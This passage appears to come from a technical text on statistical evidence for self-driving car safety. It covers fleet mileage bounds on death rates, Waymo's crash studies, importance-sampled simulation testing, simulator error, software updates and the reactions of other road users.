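An alternative to modelling other drivers is to let the car drive among them and record outcomes such as deaths. The standard calculation for deaths, published by Kalra and Paddock in 2016, uses the American rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the zero-failure bound described earlier applies, with miles in place of drives. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American rate, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

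Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles in total to show the same thing. A fleet that has deaths at exactly half the human rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, over which it would have six deaths, compared with twelve for human drivers.

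Comparing the rates of more frequent events requires far less driving. If human drivers have a certain type of crash twice per million miles, about 6 million miles of driving can be enough to show that a fleet with half that rate is better. Comparisons of real fleets therefore concentrate on injury crashes and other common crashes.

The largest such comparisons come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at the company covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found that crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, still less than half the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires even if nobody dies. The evidence on injuries was strong by then, but the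 mileage was too small to establish whether deaths were also less frequent.

Such studies have the usual problems of comparisons without random assignment. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, and they drive on different roads and at different times, so researchers have to adjust the human crash rate. Another limitation is that the company analysed its own cars, although outsiders can check much of the crash data.

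The main limitation of these figures for judging learned policies is that they describe a complete service. The crash rate depends on the cars' sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of roads as well as the driving software. A low rate shows that a system with learned components can drive safely under those conditions, but not how much the learning contributed, whether a fallback triggered by low confidence works, or whether another company's policy is safe.

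### Making dangerous situations more frequent

Most miles are uneventful and teach a tester little about crashes. *Accelerated testing* uses a simulator to make dangerous situations more common, then reweights the results to correct for this. The estimated crash rate per encounter is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1{crash in run i} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the scenario in run i, p is its probability on real roads and q its probability in the test. This is importance sampling again, with the scenarios reweighted instead of the car's actions.

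For example, suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, where another car pulls in just ahead, and the automated car crashes in 1% of these and in no other encounters. Its crash rate is 1 in a million encounters. Estimating this rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 million ordinary simulated encounters. If the tester makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins and weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for this, about 19,000 encounters give the same precision.

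This 5,000-fold saving is realistic. In 2023, researchers led by Shuo Feng and Henry Liu trained simulated traffic to challenge the car at critical moments and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, which removes errors in the model of the car but not in the model of other drivers.

However, the saving applies only to the estimate, not to a guaranteed bound. An ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so one crash there would count as much as 10,000 crashes in dangerous cut-ins. If ordinary encounters cause another crash per million, the true rate is twice the estimate, but 19,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including such a crash.

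A concentration inequality has to account for that possibility. With weights of up to 2 and 19,000 runs, the last term of the empirical Bernstein margin alone is 0.0009, or 900 times the estimated crash rate. The tester can avoid this by assuming that ordinary encounters are harmless. Without that assumption, the tester needs about 3 million ordinary encounters without a crash to show that they cause at most one crash per million, and accelerating the dangerous encounters doesn't reduce that number.

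All these calculations also assume that the simulator is correct. If real drivers leave less room than simulated ones, and the car crashes in 3% of dangerous cut-ins instead of 1%, the estimate is a third of the true rate, however many simulations are run. The estimate is also too low if dangerous cut-ins are more common on real roads than p implies. It leaves out any hazard that the designers didn't think of, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

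Small errors in a simulator can cause large errors in the estimated crash probability. Suppose the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most 0.001% at each step. Over an encounter of 100 steps, the crash probability can then be wrong by up to 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the rate in the example. This is a worst case, and most simulators' errors will partly cancel. But nobody can confirm that they cancel in near-collisions without comparing the simulator to many real near-collisions, which are scarce.

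### Software updates and reactions

A bound calculated from miles driven applies to the software version that drove them. If a fleet covers 2 million miles a week and receives new software every month, each version drives about 8.7 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on that version's death rate is about 35 per 100 million miles, 32 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

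Adding up the miles driven by all versions gives a valid bound on their average death rate, but not on the latest version's rate. If ten versions each drive 27.5 million miles without a death, for a total of 275 million, their average rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The newest version could still have a rate of 10.9 if the other nine had a rate of zero.

A developer can argue that an update changed only how the car parks, so the old evidence about motorways still applies. This is often reasonable, but it is an engineering judgement with no error probability δ attached. The argument is also harder to make for a neural network, because retraining on parking data can alter decisions elsewhere. Cao, Jiang and colleagues claim continuous improvement. If this held, it would solve the problem, because every earlier mile would count as evidence that the current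 policy performs at least that well. Without a proven error rate for the confidence value, a car that learns as it drives has to be treated as a new version after every update.

Other road users add a further difficulty because they react to what the car does. Drivers in a replayed recording can't react, so one who braked for the original car will brake at the same moment even if the new policy has stopped somewhere else. Simulated drivers can respond, but often only according to fixed rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) extends model checking to situations the car can't fully observe, but its simulated human drivers follow the same hand-written policy as one of the baselines.

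A learned policy can come to depend on the rules in its simulator. If simulated drivers always brake when a car edges into the junction, edging forward saves time and never causes a crash, so training reinforces it. A real driver who is looking at a phone may not brake, and the same behavior can then cause a crash.

Plus (2026), a company that develops automated trucks, describes a different approach, in which every simulated driver learns by reinforcement and pursues its own goals. The company argues that conflicts between these goals create richer and more challenging practice than fixed rules do. However, its simulated drivers operate under strict constraints against intentional collisions and leaving the road, and programs that learn to drive well among one another may not drive like a tired or drunk person. The approach widens the range of behaviour in training but does not show how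 closely that behaviour matches real traffic.

People also change their habits over months. Pedestrians who find that automated cars always stop for them may start to step out without looking, and drivers may learn that they can push in front of them. An off-policy bound can still hold when people react during a single drive, provided that their reactions depend only on the recorded situation and the car's actions, but not when their habits change. The crash rate per mile can then rise even though the software and the tests it passed are unchanged.
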